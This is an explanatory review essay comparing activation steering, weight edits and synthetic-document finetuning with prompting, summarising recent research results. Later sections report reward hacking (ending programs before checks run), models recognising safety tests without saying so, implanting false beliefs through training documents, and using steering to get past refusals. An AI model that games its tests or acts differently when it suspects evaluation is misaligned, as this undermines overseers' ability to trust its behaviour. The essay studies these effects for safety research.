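A large model can sometimes recover from steering partway through its answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models with SAE features unrelated to the question. They asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probabilities while steering it with a feature for body positions. The model wrote about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, though it also mentioned an irrelevant law of optics. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

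Llama 3.3 70B recovered openly like this in 3.8 percent of its steered answers, and the four smaller models did so in less than 1 percent. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. Recovery was most common at moderate strengths. Stronger steering made the text repetitive, and the model recovered less often.

Much of this recovery seems to come from the model reading its own text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening, it attempted to correct itself 7 to 13.5 percent of the time, and about 95 percent of those attempts succeeded. The steered model made attempts only 2 to 3 percent of the time, and about half succeeded, so the steering vector made recovery harder. But the text doesn't explain all of the recovery, because the steered model stayed on topic better after correcting itself than when given an on-topic passage of the same length.

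An instruction also helped the model resist steering. When the prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, the share of steered answers in which it successfully recovered rose from 3.8 to 14.8 percent.

### Edited weights

A weight edit can create the same mismatch. ROME adds a vector Λ to the edited layer's output, scaled according to the token's key, so it affects later layers as a steering vector would. ROME doesn't retrain those layers, and its method for choosing the new value doesn't require the resulting activation to resemble an ordinary one.

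The proof about unreachable states doesn't apply directly to edited models, because an edited model computes all its activations from prompts. It is more useful to compare those activations with the original model's, which the later layers learned to use.

A single edit may shift the residual stream only slightly, and an edit that leaves other abilities intact probably does. The unusually large edits that disabled GPT-2 XL and GPT-J could easily push it well outside its usual range. Distribution shift would also fit Ren and colleagues' finding that accuracy collapsed at about the same time as ROME edits disturbed the strongest output directions. But interference between keys could have caused both the collapse and the disturbance, with unfamiliar activations playing no special part.

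Luo and colleagues' diffusion model could help separate these explanations. Someone could train it on activations from the original model, then use it to correct the activations of a heavily edited one. If the text became fluent again while the model kept its new facts, unfamiliar activations would be a major cause of the damage. If the text stayed broken, the edits had probably destroyed information that the later layers needed.

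## Steering methods designed to imitate a prompt

An instruction changes activations by different amounts at different tokens, takes effect through many layers, and produces states that later layers were trained to use. A fixed vector added at one layer has none of these properties. If one of them explains why prompting works better, a steering method that copies it should work about as well as prompting. Several methods from 2026 make it possible to test this, although they were designed mainly to improve steering.

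### A learned strength for every token

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte introduced Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), which builds on their finding that an instruction changes some tokens' activations a lot and others hardly at all. PSR still steers along a single direction z in each layer, but it computes a separate strength for each token:

h → h + α·s(h)·z

s(h) = max(0, h·w + b)

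Training finds the direction z, the vector w and the number b, while α scales the whole intervention. If h·w + b is −2 at one token and 3 at another, PSR adds nothing at the first token and 3αz at the second. This imitates attention, with w playing a role similar to that of the instruction's keys.

To train PSR, Heyman and Vandeputte took an answer that showed the desired trait and ran it through the model twice, once with the instruction in the prompt and once with PSR instead. They then adjusted PSR to bring the activations from the second run closer to those from the first. One version acts at a single layer, while the other acts at every layer, with a separate z, w and b for each, all trained together. They also tried training PSR to make the answer's text more probable, without matching activations.

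On AxBench, the all-layer version of PSR trained on activations beat the prompt on both models. It scored 0.871 on Gemma 2 2B, where the prompt scored 0.731, and 1.120 on the 9B model, where the prompt scored 1.075. The improvement came from expressing the concept more strongly. On the 2B model, the average concept rating was 1.064 with PSR and 0.719 with the prompt, but relevance was lower, at 1.427 with PSR and 1.760 with the prompt. PSR still scored higher overall because many of the prompted answers left the concept out and scored zero. On the 9B model, relevance fell less, from 1.858 with the prompt to 1.743 with PSR.

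PSR also did well at giving models a persona, tested on three traits (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate). The researchers tuned each method's strength until its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, all-layer PSR scored 92.5 for the traits on Llama 3.2 3B, 96.4 on Llama 3.1 8B and 83.9 on Qwen 2.5 7B. The prompt scored 91.5, 95.7 and 71.6. A difference-in-means vector at one layer scored no more than 35 on any model.

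### Which property closes the gap

Unlike ordinary steering, all-layer PSR varies the strength from token to token, acts at every layer, and learns from prompted activations. Heyman and Vandeputte tested every combination of these three properties. The table also includes results from IFEval for 12 kinds of formatting instruction, such as using only lowercase letters. The steered models' prompts did not include the instruction.

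| Layers | Strength | Training target | AxBench 2B | AxBench 9B | IFEval 2B (%) | IFEval 9B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Constant | Text | 0.504 | 0.633 | 10.7 | 13.4 |
| One | Constant | Activations | 0.311 | 0.903 | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| One | Varying | Text | 0.618 | 0.667 | 54.9 | 66.1 |
| One | Varying | Activations | 0.367 | 0.900 | 39.0 | 47.5 |
| All | Constant | Text | 0.792 | 0.757 | 36.9 | 50.4 |
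| All | Constant | Activations | 0.783 | 1.053 | 18.4 | 19.0 |
| All | Varying | Text | 0.690 | 0.827 | 68.7 | 71.9 |
| All | Varying | Activations | 0.871 | 1.120 | 61.2 | 71.3 |
| Prompt | | | 0.731 | 1.075 | 66.8 | 85.7 |

Each property's average effect comes from comparing the pairs of rows that differ only in that property:

| Change | AxBench 2B | AxBench 9B | IFEval 2B (points) | IFEval 9B (points) |
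|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers instead of one | +0.33 | +0.16 | +17.5 | +18.2 |
| Varying strength instead of constant | +0.04 | +0.04 | +36.8 | +40.3 |
| Activations as the target instead of text | −0.07 | +0.27 | −10.5 | −12.8 |

Varying the steering strength from token to token barely matters on AxBench. A constant vector at every layer, trained on prompted activations, scores 1.053 on the 9B model, almost as high as the prompt. Most of the gain comes from the training target and from acting at every layer. On the personas, varying the strength also had no consistent effect when steering acted at every layer. When steering acted at only one layer, varying the strength raised the scores by 9 to 25 points with activations as the training target and by 1 to 10 points with text.

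Varying the strength matters most on IFEval. Putting an answer in quotation marks, for example, mainly requires a change at its first and last tokens, so a constant strength works poorly, whereas a concept such as baseball can come up almost anywhere in an answer. The size of the difference may partly reflect the test, because Heyman and Vandeputte fixed α at 1 on IFEval instead of tuning it. Mistral 7B was an exception, following 69.2 percent of the instructions with a constant vector at all layers, compared with 61.1 percent with the best all-layer PSR and 61.8 percent with the prompt.

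The prompt led PSR on Gemma 2 9B by 85.7 percent to 71.9, partly because PSR learns only one intervention for each kind of instruction. Five of the 12 kinds include a detail such as the number of sections. PSR can learn to divide an answer into sections, but it has no way to receive the number requested. Without those five kinds, the best PSR version scored 78.7 percent on this model and the prompt 85.4, while PSR beat the prompt on the three other models. For some kinds of instruction, the error in the activations hardly fell during training, which suggests that one direction per layer can't reproduce everything the instruction does.

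These results support the idea that prompting benefits from the model's learned ability to use context. Steering improves when it copies the uneven effect of an instruction, but it falls behind prompting again when the instruction contains details missing from the vector. The evidence on distribution shift is less consistent. Training on prompted activations should keep the model in more familiar states, and it helped on AxBench with the 9B model and for most personas. But on IFEval, the versions trained on text usually did better, even though nothing in their training kept the activations close to the prompted ones.

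### How close the imitation gets

Heyman and Vandeputte found that adding the same vector to every token's activation at one layer can leave activations there further from the prompted state than no steering does. For example, suppose an instruction moves one token's activation by 0.5 and another's by 4, and steering moves both by 2 in the same direction. The error relative to the prompt's own effect is 1.5/0.5 = 3 at the first token and 2/4 = 0.5 at the second, for an average of 1.75. Without steering, the error is 1 at both tokens.

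All-layer PSR matches the prompted activations much more closely. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, the activations it produced from layer 10 onwards were closer to the prompted ones than the activations produced by a differently worded instruction for the same trait. Constant steering at all layers also had a low error, even though it pushed every token equally. The later layers apparently redistribute the effect, which helps explain why varying the strength across tokens adds so little on AxBench.

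However, the two all-layer methods learned quite different vectors, even at layers where their activations were similar. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that a layer's vector from all-layer training doesn't necessarily show how a prompt works at that layer. A method can therefore imitate an instruction's effect without showing how the model produces it.

### Side effects outside AxBench

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested PSR independently, along with 22 other methods, in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. They also found that all-layer PSR beats prompting on AxBench's combined score. On Gemma 2 2B, it raised the concept rating more than the prompt did (1.312 points versus 0.957), but it also lowered relevance more (0.484 points versus 0.111).

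They then combined eleven measures of side effects, including knowledge, mathematics, bias and refusals of harmful requests. On both Gemma models, every steering method that expressed concepts more strongly than the prompt also caused more side effects overall. Someone who needs a very strong effect may still prefer one of these methods, since a prompt has no strength setting to turn up.

The choice of steering strength, α, may explain part of the lost relevance. PSR is trained to reproduce the prompt's effect with α at most 1, and it can do so quite closely. But its best combined score in this AxBench test came at α = 2, which pushes activations about twice as far and probably well past the prompted state.

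### How one vector can stand in for a prompt token

A prompt enters the context once and then affects later tokens through attention. In *One Token Can Be Enough* (October 2026), Zhu and Zhu asked whether steering could also work by making one early change, without intervening again.

They first prove that, for a single attention head, changing an existing token can have the same effect as adding a prompt token after it. Let the existing token have activation h_t and value v_t, and let the prompt token have activation h_p and value v_p. For a later token with query q, the head gives them the weights a_t and a_p, each the exponential of a match score. Together they contribute a_t·v_t + a_p·v_p to the weighted sum of values and a_t + a_p to the total weight. The existing token can make both contributions alone if steering gives it:

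new weight = a_t + a_p

new value = (a_t·v_t + a_p·v_p) / (a_t + a_p)

Suppose the weights are 1 and 3, and the values are (2, 0) and (0, 4). The steered token then needs a weight of 4 and a value of (0.5, 3). If the rest of the text has a total weight of 4 and an average value of (1, 1), the head's output is (0.75, 2) either way.

One added vector r has to change both the weight and the value. The proof builds it from two parts:

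r = [a_p / (a_t + a_p)]·(h_p − h_t) + c·u

The first part moves the value to the required average. The direction u changes the match score but not the value, so the number c can set the weight independently. Such a direction usually exists because a head's value vector has far fewer dimensions than the activation, so the value matrix maps many directions to zero.

The theorem assumes that the query and all other activations are the same in both runs. In a real model, steering at one layer changes the queries and context at later layers. A model also has many heads, and there may be no single vector that suits them all. The proof therefore shows that steering can match a prompt in one small part of the model, but not that it can do so throughout the model.

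The same r also works for other queries if they differ from q only in directions perpendicular to two particular key vectors. In a head with 128 dimensions, that leaves at least 126 in which the query can change freely. For queries outside the set where r works, the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from it. Each additional prompt token or steered token can add another restriction. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, an open model, the error generally grew with the number of prompt tokens or steered tokens, so adding the same vector at more positions tends to make the imitation worse.

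### Steering only the start of an answer

Prefix Steering adds an ordinary steering vector only at the last token of the prompt and sometimes at the first few generated tokens. Zhu and Zhu used difference-in-means vectors because the vector from their proof depends on the exact prompt and input. The two kinds of vector point in only partly similar directions, so the experiments test the idea of intervening early more than they test the theorem.

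They tested one-token and five-token steering on two OLMo 3 models and two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion weights. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, writing positively, writing politely, putting the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, and giving that answer in plain text. They measured the damage by checking accuracy on general knowledge questions or on the mathematics problems.

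Steering only one or five tokens often had much of the effect of steering the whole answer, and the models stayed more accurate. In one example, Zhu and Zhu steered only the last token of a request for instructions to make a dangerous drug. The model began with "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further steering. The results on answer format are more surprising, because the model has to work through a problem before it writes the part that the steering is meant to affect.

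Prompting did well on positive writing, politeness and boxed answers, while steering had a stronger effect on refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that an instruction to use plain text has to overcome the models' tendency to box mathematical answers. But they tested only one short prompt per task, such as "Respond politely and respectfully", and a better prompt might have had more effect. They also tried only four strengths of additive steering, each ten times the last. A strength in between might have reduced the damage from steering throughout the answer.

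*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model* (Xie, 2025) also found that steering works better when its strength decreases over time. Steering with an SAE feature at constant strength could make a model repeat a word such as "Since" over and over. When the strength started high and fell over the first eight or nine tokens, the model produced step-by-step mathematical reasoning. Xie compares the effect to adding one guiding token to the prompt.

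Brief steering could affect the rest of an answer in two ways. Later tokens can attend to the altered keys and values at the steered token, as they would to a prompt, or they can follow from the opening the model has already written. Zhu and Zhu's experiments don't distinguish between these mechanisms. Both depend on the model's ordinary ability to use context, so the success of brief steering fits the idea that prompts benefit from that ability.

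Prefix Steering also fits the distribution shift explanation, since it directly changes activations at far fewer tokens. But changing activations at even one token almost surely creates a state that no prompt can produce. If such a change does little damage, bad answers are more likely to come from repeated or very large departures from ordinary activations than from the mere fact that no prompt can produce the state.

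### Vectors trained for four prompt tokens

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, train a vector to be added at one layer to only the first two and last two tokens of the user's request, not to the generated tokens. They also learn the steering strength during training, so it doesn't have to be chosen for each concept afterwards.

The choice of which tokens to steer affects the results. In a trial with ten concepts on Gemma 2 9B, steering every token of the request gave the highest concept rating, 1.41, but an overall score of only 0.71. Steering four tokens lowered the concept rating to 1.14 and raised the overall score to 0.92. Steering the whole request probably makes it harder for the model to follow what the user asked.

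On AxBench, the four-token vectors scored 0.803 on the 2B model, 0.905 on the 9B model and 1.102 on Qwen 2.5 32B. The prompt scored 0.698, 1.075 and 1.060. Similar vectors added at every token scored 0.769, 0.886 and 0.982, so restricting the vector to four tokens helped only slightly on the Gemma models. The benefit was much clearer when Bao and colleagues had the models solve arithmetic problems while expressing a concept. The table shows the percentage of problems solved:

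| Model | No steering | Prompt | Vector at four tokens | Vector at every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 79.0 | 61.0 | 50.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93.0 | 88.6 | 66.8 | 4.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 97.0 | 93.4 | 79.2 | 6.9 |

Vectors added at every token left the models almost unable to solve these problems. On the Gemma models, the comparison makes the four-token vectors look somewhat better than they are, because they also steered more weakly in this test, where inputs were about 1,000 tokens long. On the Qwen model, the four-token vectors steered better than the vectors added at every token (1.08 compared with 0.90) and did far less damage to problem-solving. The prompt steered best and did the least damage on all three models, with a steering score of 1.47 on Qwen.

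Bao and colleagues warn that a vector made for steering every token can't be reused unchanged on a few prompt tokens, because the best directions differ. Yet Prefix Steering uses the same direction for brief and continuous steering, though it chooses a new strength for each duration. Its tasks involve broad behaviours such as refusal and politeness, where a rough direction may be enough. Working an arbitrary concept into an answer to an unrelated question probably requires a more precise vector.

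### What the imitations take from prompts

PSR needs a prompt that already works. For each persona, Heyman and Vandeputte prompted the model to write 1,000 answers that showed the trait, then removed those that were incoherent or didn't show it clearly enough. PSR was therefore trained only on the prompt's successful answers. This could help it score higher than the prompt, whose score includes the failed answers, even if steering itself has no advantage.

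Other methods borrow from prompting less directly. Zhu and Zhu built their vectors for the two answer formats by comparing activations with and without the formatting instruction, but they built their vectors for refusal, sentiment and politeness from ordinary labelled examples. Bao and colleagues trained on answers that GPT-4o-mini had written to include each concept, so a different model had already fitted the concept to the request.

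This limits what we can learn about the directions inside a model when a steering method beats prompting. Once a model has turned an instruction into suitable activations or answers, training on them can often compress much of the result into a few vectors. Finding those vectors without such examples is harder, and the methods that come closest to doing so, such as difference in means and SAE features, also trail furthest behind prompting on AxBench.

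## Where prompting fails and changes to the model hold

In most of the comparisons so far, nothing in the conversation contradicted the prompt, whether it was the instruction to mention baseball or the RippleEdits sentence that began "Imagine that". Prompting does worse when someone tells the model to doubt what it has read, or when an attacker adds text designed to override the prompt. Changes to weights or activations can hold up better in these cases, though not all of them do.

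### Training on documents from an invented world

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how firmly a model holds facts that researchers have put into it. They used 24 false facts in four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant falsehoods | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of the distance |
| Subtle falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete seals its own cracks by absorbing methane |
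| False events before the model's knowledge ends | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf in 2022 |
| False events after the model's knowledge ends | 5 | President Trump dropped the April 2025 tariffs within days |

For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, then tried to put that world into Llama 3.3 70B in three ways. For prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes the weights only in directions that hardly affect other facts. AlphaEdit needs short claims, so they split each description into sentences, such as one giving 450°F as the best temperature for baking a cake (the usual figure is 350°F).

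The third method was synthetic document finetuning. A language model listed kinds of document that might mention the fact, such as textbooks and news articles, then planned, wrote and revised individual documents. The researchers trained Llama to predict the text of 40,000 of these, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Every synthetic document began with a short tag that was included in the input but that the model was not trained to predict. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tended to mention the new fact when answering unrelated questions.

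### Using the fact and defending it

Some tests checked whether the model used the fact when nobody mentioned it. For the cake fact, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

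Prompting and document training both got the model to use the facts in these tasks, though less well for blatant falsehoods. AlphaEdit mostly failed, as it had on Ren and colleagues' portability questions. Document training could affect surprisingly distant questions. For example, a model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The results for the most recent events are less informative, because the unedited model already treated many of the false versions as more plausible than the true ones.

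The methods differed much more when Slocum and colleagues challenged each model. They told it "You were just finetuned on something false" and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the false fact. They also had Claude argue against the false fact over four turns. The prompted model often gave up the fact, while the document-trained model mostly kept to it and sometimes argued back using details from the invented world.

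Blatant falsehoods were the exception, as the model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it. For other facts, even long reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues put six facts into Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, and had it write up to 1,200 tokens of critical reasoning before answering. The model changed its position partway through in 10 percent of cases or fewer. In one case it wrote that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F.

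A model that drops a claim from its prompt when someone tells it to rely on common sense is following the newer instruction, and many users would want that. It is a failure only for someone who needs the model to maintain the claim throughout the conversation.

### Does the model represent the fact as true?

Slocum and colleagues also trained linear probes on unrelated general knowledge to separate true statements from false ones using the model's activations, then applied them to the implanted facts. After either prompting or document training, the probes usually classified the new fact as true and the original one as false. But when the researchers added the instruction to scrutinise its beliefs, the probes' scores for the new fact fell further in the prompted model than in the trained one, much as the prompted model's answers had changed.

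A stricter test implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained a probe on these and on 20 facts they had not implanted, and tested it on one held-out subject at a time. The probe classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but with document training it missed all the false events set after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five set before it. Even when the probe classified a fact as false, that doesn't prove the model disbelieved it. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than web text does, and the probe seems to have partly detected how ordinary a statement sounded.

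### Input against weights, or learning against formulas

The results don't divide neatly into prompts on one side and weight changes on the other:

| Method | What changes | How | Used in related tasks | Under challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 prompts | Input | The model reads a text | Mostly | Often collapses |
| AlphaEdit | Weights | A formula | Rarely | Fails |
| Document training | Weights | Training on many texts | Mostly | Mostly holds, except for blatant falsehoods |

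AlphaEdit and document training both change the weights, but only document training led the model to use the facts in related tasks. This seems to depend on whether the change goes through the model's own ability to learn from text. AlphaEdit links a key to a value without the model working through what the fact implies. Giving AlphaEdit many more rewordings of each claim did not consistently help.

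The size of the change doesn't explain the difference. Slocum and colleagues repeated the document training with rank-one LoRA adapters, whose updates have the same form as a ROME edit. The beliefs were weak after one pass through the documents but strong after ten. So a very simple weight change can hold a fact well if training finds it. The comparison is imperfect because an adapter can change many matrices at once and the documents contain far more information than a list of short claims.

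Training on a description alone is not enough either. When the researchers replaced the documents with 40,000 paraphrases of a single description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on questions about consequences. Lampinen and colleagues had a similar result when they added inferences to their training data. The consequences apparently have to appear in the training text, and varied documents include more of them.

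Holding out under challenge needs a different explanation, because the prompted model also learned from text and still gave way. A prompt leaves the old fact in the weights, where a later message can bring it back, while document training weakens that fact. The model also seems to be far less critical of text during training than when it reads a prompt. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. When asked, the model easily recognised such documents as untrustworthy, yet training on them implanted the facts about as well as training without the notice, except for the blatantly false ones.

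The beliefs did not form when the researchers trained the model on conversations in which the system prompt told it to pretend that the facts were true. Once they removed that prompt, the model went back to the truth, because it had learned to play along only in a particular context. So the divide is only partly between input and weights, since training can also produce a change that depends on the input.

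### How deep the trained belief goes

The document-trained model may still be role-playing, only more persistently. The LessWrong post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current tests can't distinguish a model that believes something from one that is role-playing the belief. Slocum and colleagues found that a model prompted to pretend gives up the false claim under scrutiny, while document-trained models mostly don't. This is evidence against simple role-play, but not against a role that the model maintains when questioned.

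Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether such a belief affects what a model learns later. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test, for example by ending a program before the checks run. Models that learn to do this can start to behave badly in unrelated situations. A training prompt that calls the hacking acceptable can prevent this. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then trained it on coding problems where it could cheat.

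The model passed the belief tests, including debates, but the belief did not protect it from misalignment when it learned to hack. Its misalignment scores afterward ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. With the prompt instead of the documents, scores stayed close to those of models that had not learned to hack. Document training did steer later learning when the documents linked hacking to an ethical stance that the model had not already associated with hacking. Jose and Stastny suggest that document training has trouble overriding existing associations, which may also be why blatant falsehoods are hard to implant.

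In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, training models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis shifted their answers to direct questions but not their behaviour on other tasks. These documents were meant to change opinions, so the result doesn't contradict Slocum and colleagues' findings on facts, but it is a reason not to extend those findings to values.

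Document training can also damage unrelated beliefs. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained Qwen3 14B on documents about invented companies and AI models, and it became much more likely to treat fiction as real. The probability it gave that Harry Potter is real rose from 1 to 55 percent, and the probability for *Blade Runner*'s Tyrell Corporation rose from 3 to 53 percent. Adding a tag like the one Slocum and colleagues used reduced the average probability for well-known fiction from 51.7 to 25.7 percent, but the model also showed the intended behaviour less strongly.

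Nutter and colleagues propose a remedy called grafting. They train the base model on the documents, then add the resulting weight change to the instruction-tuned model:

W_grafted = W_instruct + ΔW_base

The documents then never interfere directly with instruction training. With five false facts, grafting produced slightly weaker beliefs than the usual method (82 out of 100, compared with 93), but it avoided 73 percent of the drift on made-up names and 94 percent of the loss of ability.

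### When a prompt is the wrong tool

A model can quote its prompt, discuss it and treat it as evidence. When researchers use a system prompt to study how a model would behave if it believed a claim, the model may write about the prompt instead of acting as if the claim were true. A user's message or a retrieved web page can also contradict the prompt. Developers train models to give system prompts priority, but all of this text passes through the same attention layers, so the priority is learned and can fail.

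Changes to the model aren't always hidden either. When Slocum and colleagues asked document-trained models whether they had any surprising beliefs, the models often named the implanted fact. Models can also learn to detect steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations. The best model detected 95.5 percent of the vectors, named the right concept 71.2 percent of the time and raised no false alarms. But detecting a vector did not help the models resist it, and they were easier to steer than before the fine-tuning.

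Prompts also cost money on every call. If a service charges one dollar per million input tokens, a 500-token prompt costs $0.0005 per call, or $80 over 160,000 calls. Slocum and colleagues spent about $80 per fact on generating documents, so a busy service could quickly recover that expense by dropping the prompt, though it would also have to pay for the training. Providers can reduce the cost of a prompt by storing its keys and values and reusing them for the next user, but the prompt still takes up room and every later token still has to attend to it. A hundred such prompts would fill 50,000 tokens of context, which is why systems with many facts retrieve only the relevant ones. These drawbacks matter little for a single instruction that may change next week, and a prompt is then far cheaper than training.

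### Is steering harder to override?

The best case for steering over prompting comes from jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get a model past its safety training. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, introduced Steering Target Atoms (STA), which builds a vector from many SAE features. For each feature j, they measure how much more active it is in safe answers than in unsafe ones, and how much more often it is active at all. They keep the features that pass a threshold on both measures and add up their directions:

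z = Σⱼ Δaⱼdⱼ

Here Δaⱼ is the difference in average activity and dⱼ is the feature's direction. (They also add the SAE's constant b.) They tested the vectors on SafeEdit, a set of harmful requests that uses 48 kinds of jailbreak. These are the results for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, along with its accuracy on school mathematics problems:

| Method | Attacks resisted (%) | Problems solved (%) |
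|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 70.37 | 75.66 |
| Handwritten prompt | 78.74 | 74.83 |
| Automatically written prompt | 75.56 | 75.66 |
| Difference in means | 91.48 | 75.21 |
| STA | 95.78 | 71.65 |

Even the simple difference in means resisted far more attacks than either prompt, with almost no loss of mathematical ability. Wang and colleagues also turned the prompts into vectors by running the model with and without each prompt and subtracting the activations at one token. These vectors resisted more attacks than the prompts they came from. Because each vector had the same content as its prompt, this is good evidence that the form of the intervention matters.

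This may be because many jailbreaks draw the model's attention away from the harmful part of a request. Wang and colleagues found that the model paid more attention to the harmful words when it was steered than when it was prompted. An attacker can add text that competes with a prompt for attention, but the steering vector is added regardless of what the text contains.

Steering also varied the share of attacks resisted over a wider range. Changing the steering strength moved it between 16.6 and 100 percent, while changing the type and number of examples in the prompt, up to 16, moved it between 58.8 and 83.4 percent. But the 100 percent figure is misleading, because at high strengths the model resisted attacks by writing repetitive, harmless text.

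These results don't show that steering is more robust in general. Refusing harmful requests is one broad behaviour, which suits a fixed vector, and STA did much worse on personality. The jailbreaks were also designed to defeat safeguards that rely on text or training, and nobody adapted them to the vector. Tests of knowledge and mathematics don't measure whether the steered model refused more harmless requests, as Phi-3 Mini did when researchers steered it towards refusal.

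In later experiments, Mishra and colleagues used steering to get past the refusals of a model with extra safety training, so the same robustness can help an attacker who has access to the activations. But text can also weaken steering. McKenzie and colleagues reduced its effect by prompting Llama 3.3 70B to get back on track, although the steering vector still overrode the prompt most of the time.

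### Steering against test recognition

Safety testers want to know how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, which gives them a reason to change it without telling it anything. Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* warns that even a perfect understanding of a model's behaviour in contrived tests probably isn't enough to give confidence about its behaviour in the real world.

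Prompting is a clumsy way to remove a model's suspicion that it is being tested. A prompt that denies that the conversation is a test raises the subject, and one that forbids talk of tests may only hide what the model has recognised. Models can also recognise tests without mentioning them when no prompt forbids it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent of tests and Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned the possibility unprompted in 2.3 percent of cases, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5.

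Another way is to find directions associated with recognising a test and steer the activations away from them. Anthropic tried this on Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time (*System Card*, 2026). According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the results, the steered model cooperated more with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Steering had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation, and the model still behaved better than two earlier Claude models did without steering.

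The extra cooperation could mean the model had been behaving better because it suspected a test. It could also be a side effect, since a vector for test recognition may overlap with one for caution. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b, vectors for sycophancy raised test recognition about as much as vectors for scheming did. If such different vectors have similar effects, a change in behaviour after steering doesn't show what caused it.

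Results differ in other models. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), steering Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B to suppress test recognition barely changed its self-preservation score. Steering it toward test recognition lowered the score from 56.7 to 39.9 percent and raised the share of answers with words about testing from 0.8 to 5.2 percent. The model seldom mentioned tests before steering, so there may have been little to suppress.

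None of these experiments shows that steering changes test recognition more than a prompt does, and Donnelly and colleagues found the reverse. They trained Qwen3.5 27B to put a special symbol in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without discussing this in its reasoning. Telling the model it was being tested raised the symbol's frequency from 5.0 to 94.3 percent on one set of harmful requests, but had almost no effect on a set of tasks where the model acts as an agent. Steering vectors added at six layers changed the symbol's frequency less than prompts did.

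The comparison favours prompts somewhat, because the model had learned the rule from synthetic documents, and a prompt that announces a test states the rule's condition outright. Making a model suspect a test is also easier than persuading it that there isn't one. A more basic problem for steering is that none of the methods Donnelly and colleagues tried for reading activations, including ten linear probes, reliably predicted whether the symbol would appear. A tester who uses steering to suppress test recognition therefore can't easily check whether the model has stopped recognising the test or has only stopped mentioning it.

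## What the comparisons mean for controlling models through their internals

Many interpretability researchers hope to make models safer by finding out how a network produces an unwanted behaviour and changing the part responsible. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes a system that would let experts in any subject ask why a model behaved as it did, get an explanation in familiar terms and order a targeted correction. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* organises the field around much the same steps. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* casts doubt on this approach by arguing that complex systems can't easily be reduced to simple mechanisms.

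The comparisons with prompting weaken safety plans that change a model's internals much more than plans that only read its activations. Researchers can often detect a concept in the activations, but the direction that detects it may steer the model badly, and the layer where a fact seems to be stored may be the wrong one to edit.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

Besides steering, AxBench tested detection, with each method judging whether a text contained a given concept. To make this harder, some texts without the concept used a related word in a different sense. For difference in means, Wu and colleagues took the dot product of the vector with the activation at each token and kept the highest value.

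The detection scores are AUROCs, which measure the chance that a random text with the concept gets a higher reading than a random text without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Difference in means scored 0.942, prompting a language model scored 0.929, and SAE features scored 0.695. Difference in means therefore detected concepts slightly better than prompting did, although its steering score was about a quarter of prompting's.

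A vector can detect a concept in a model's activations and still fail to steer the model, because later layers may not use the signal it detects. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and both are 1 when the text is about the sea and 0 otherwise. If later layers use only the first number to choose the next word, the vector (0, 1) detects text about the sea perfectly, but adding it to an activation doesn't change the output.

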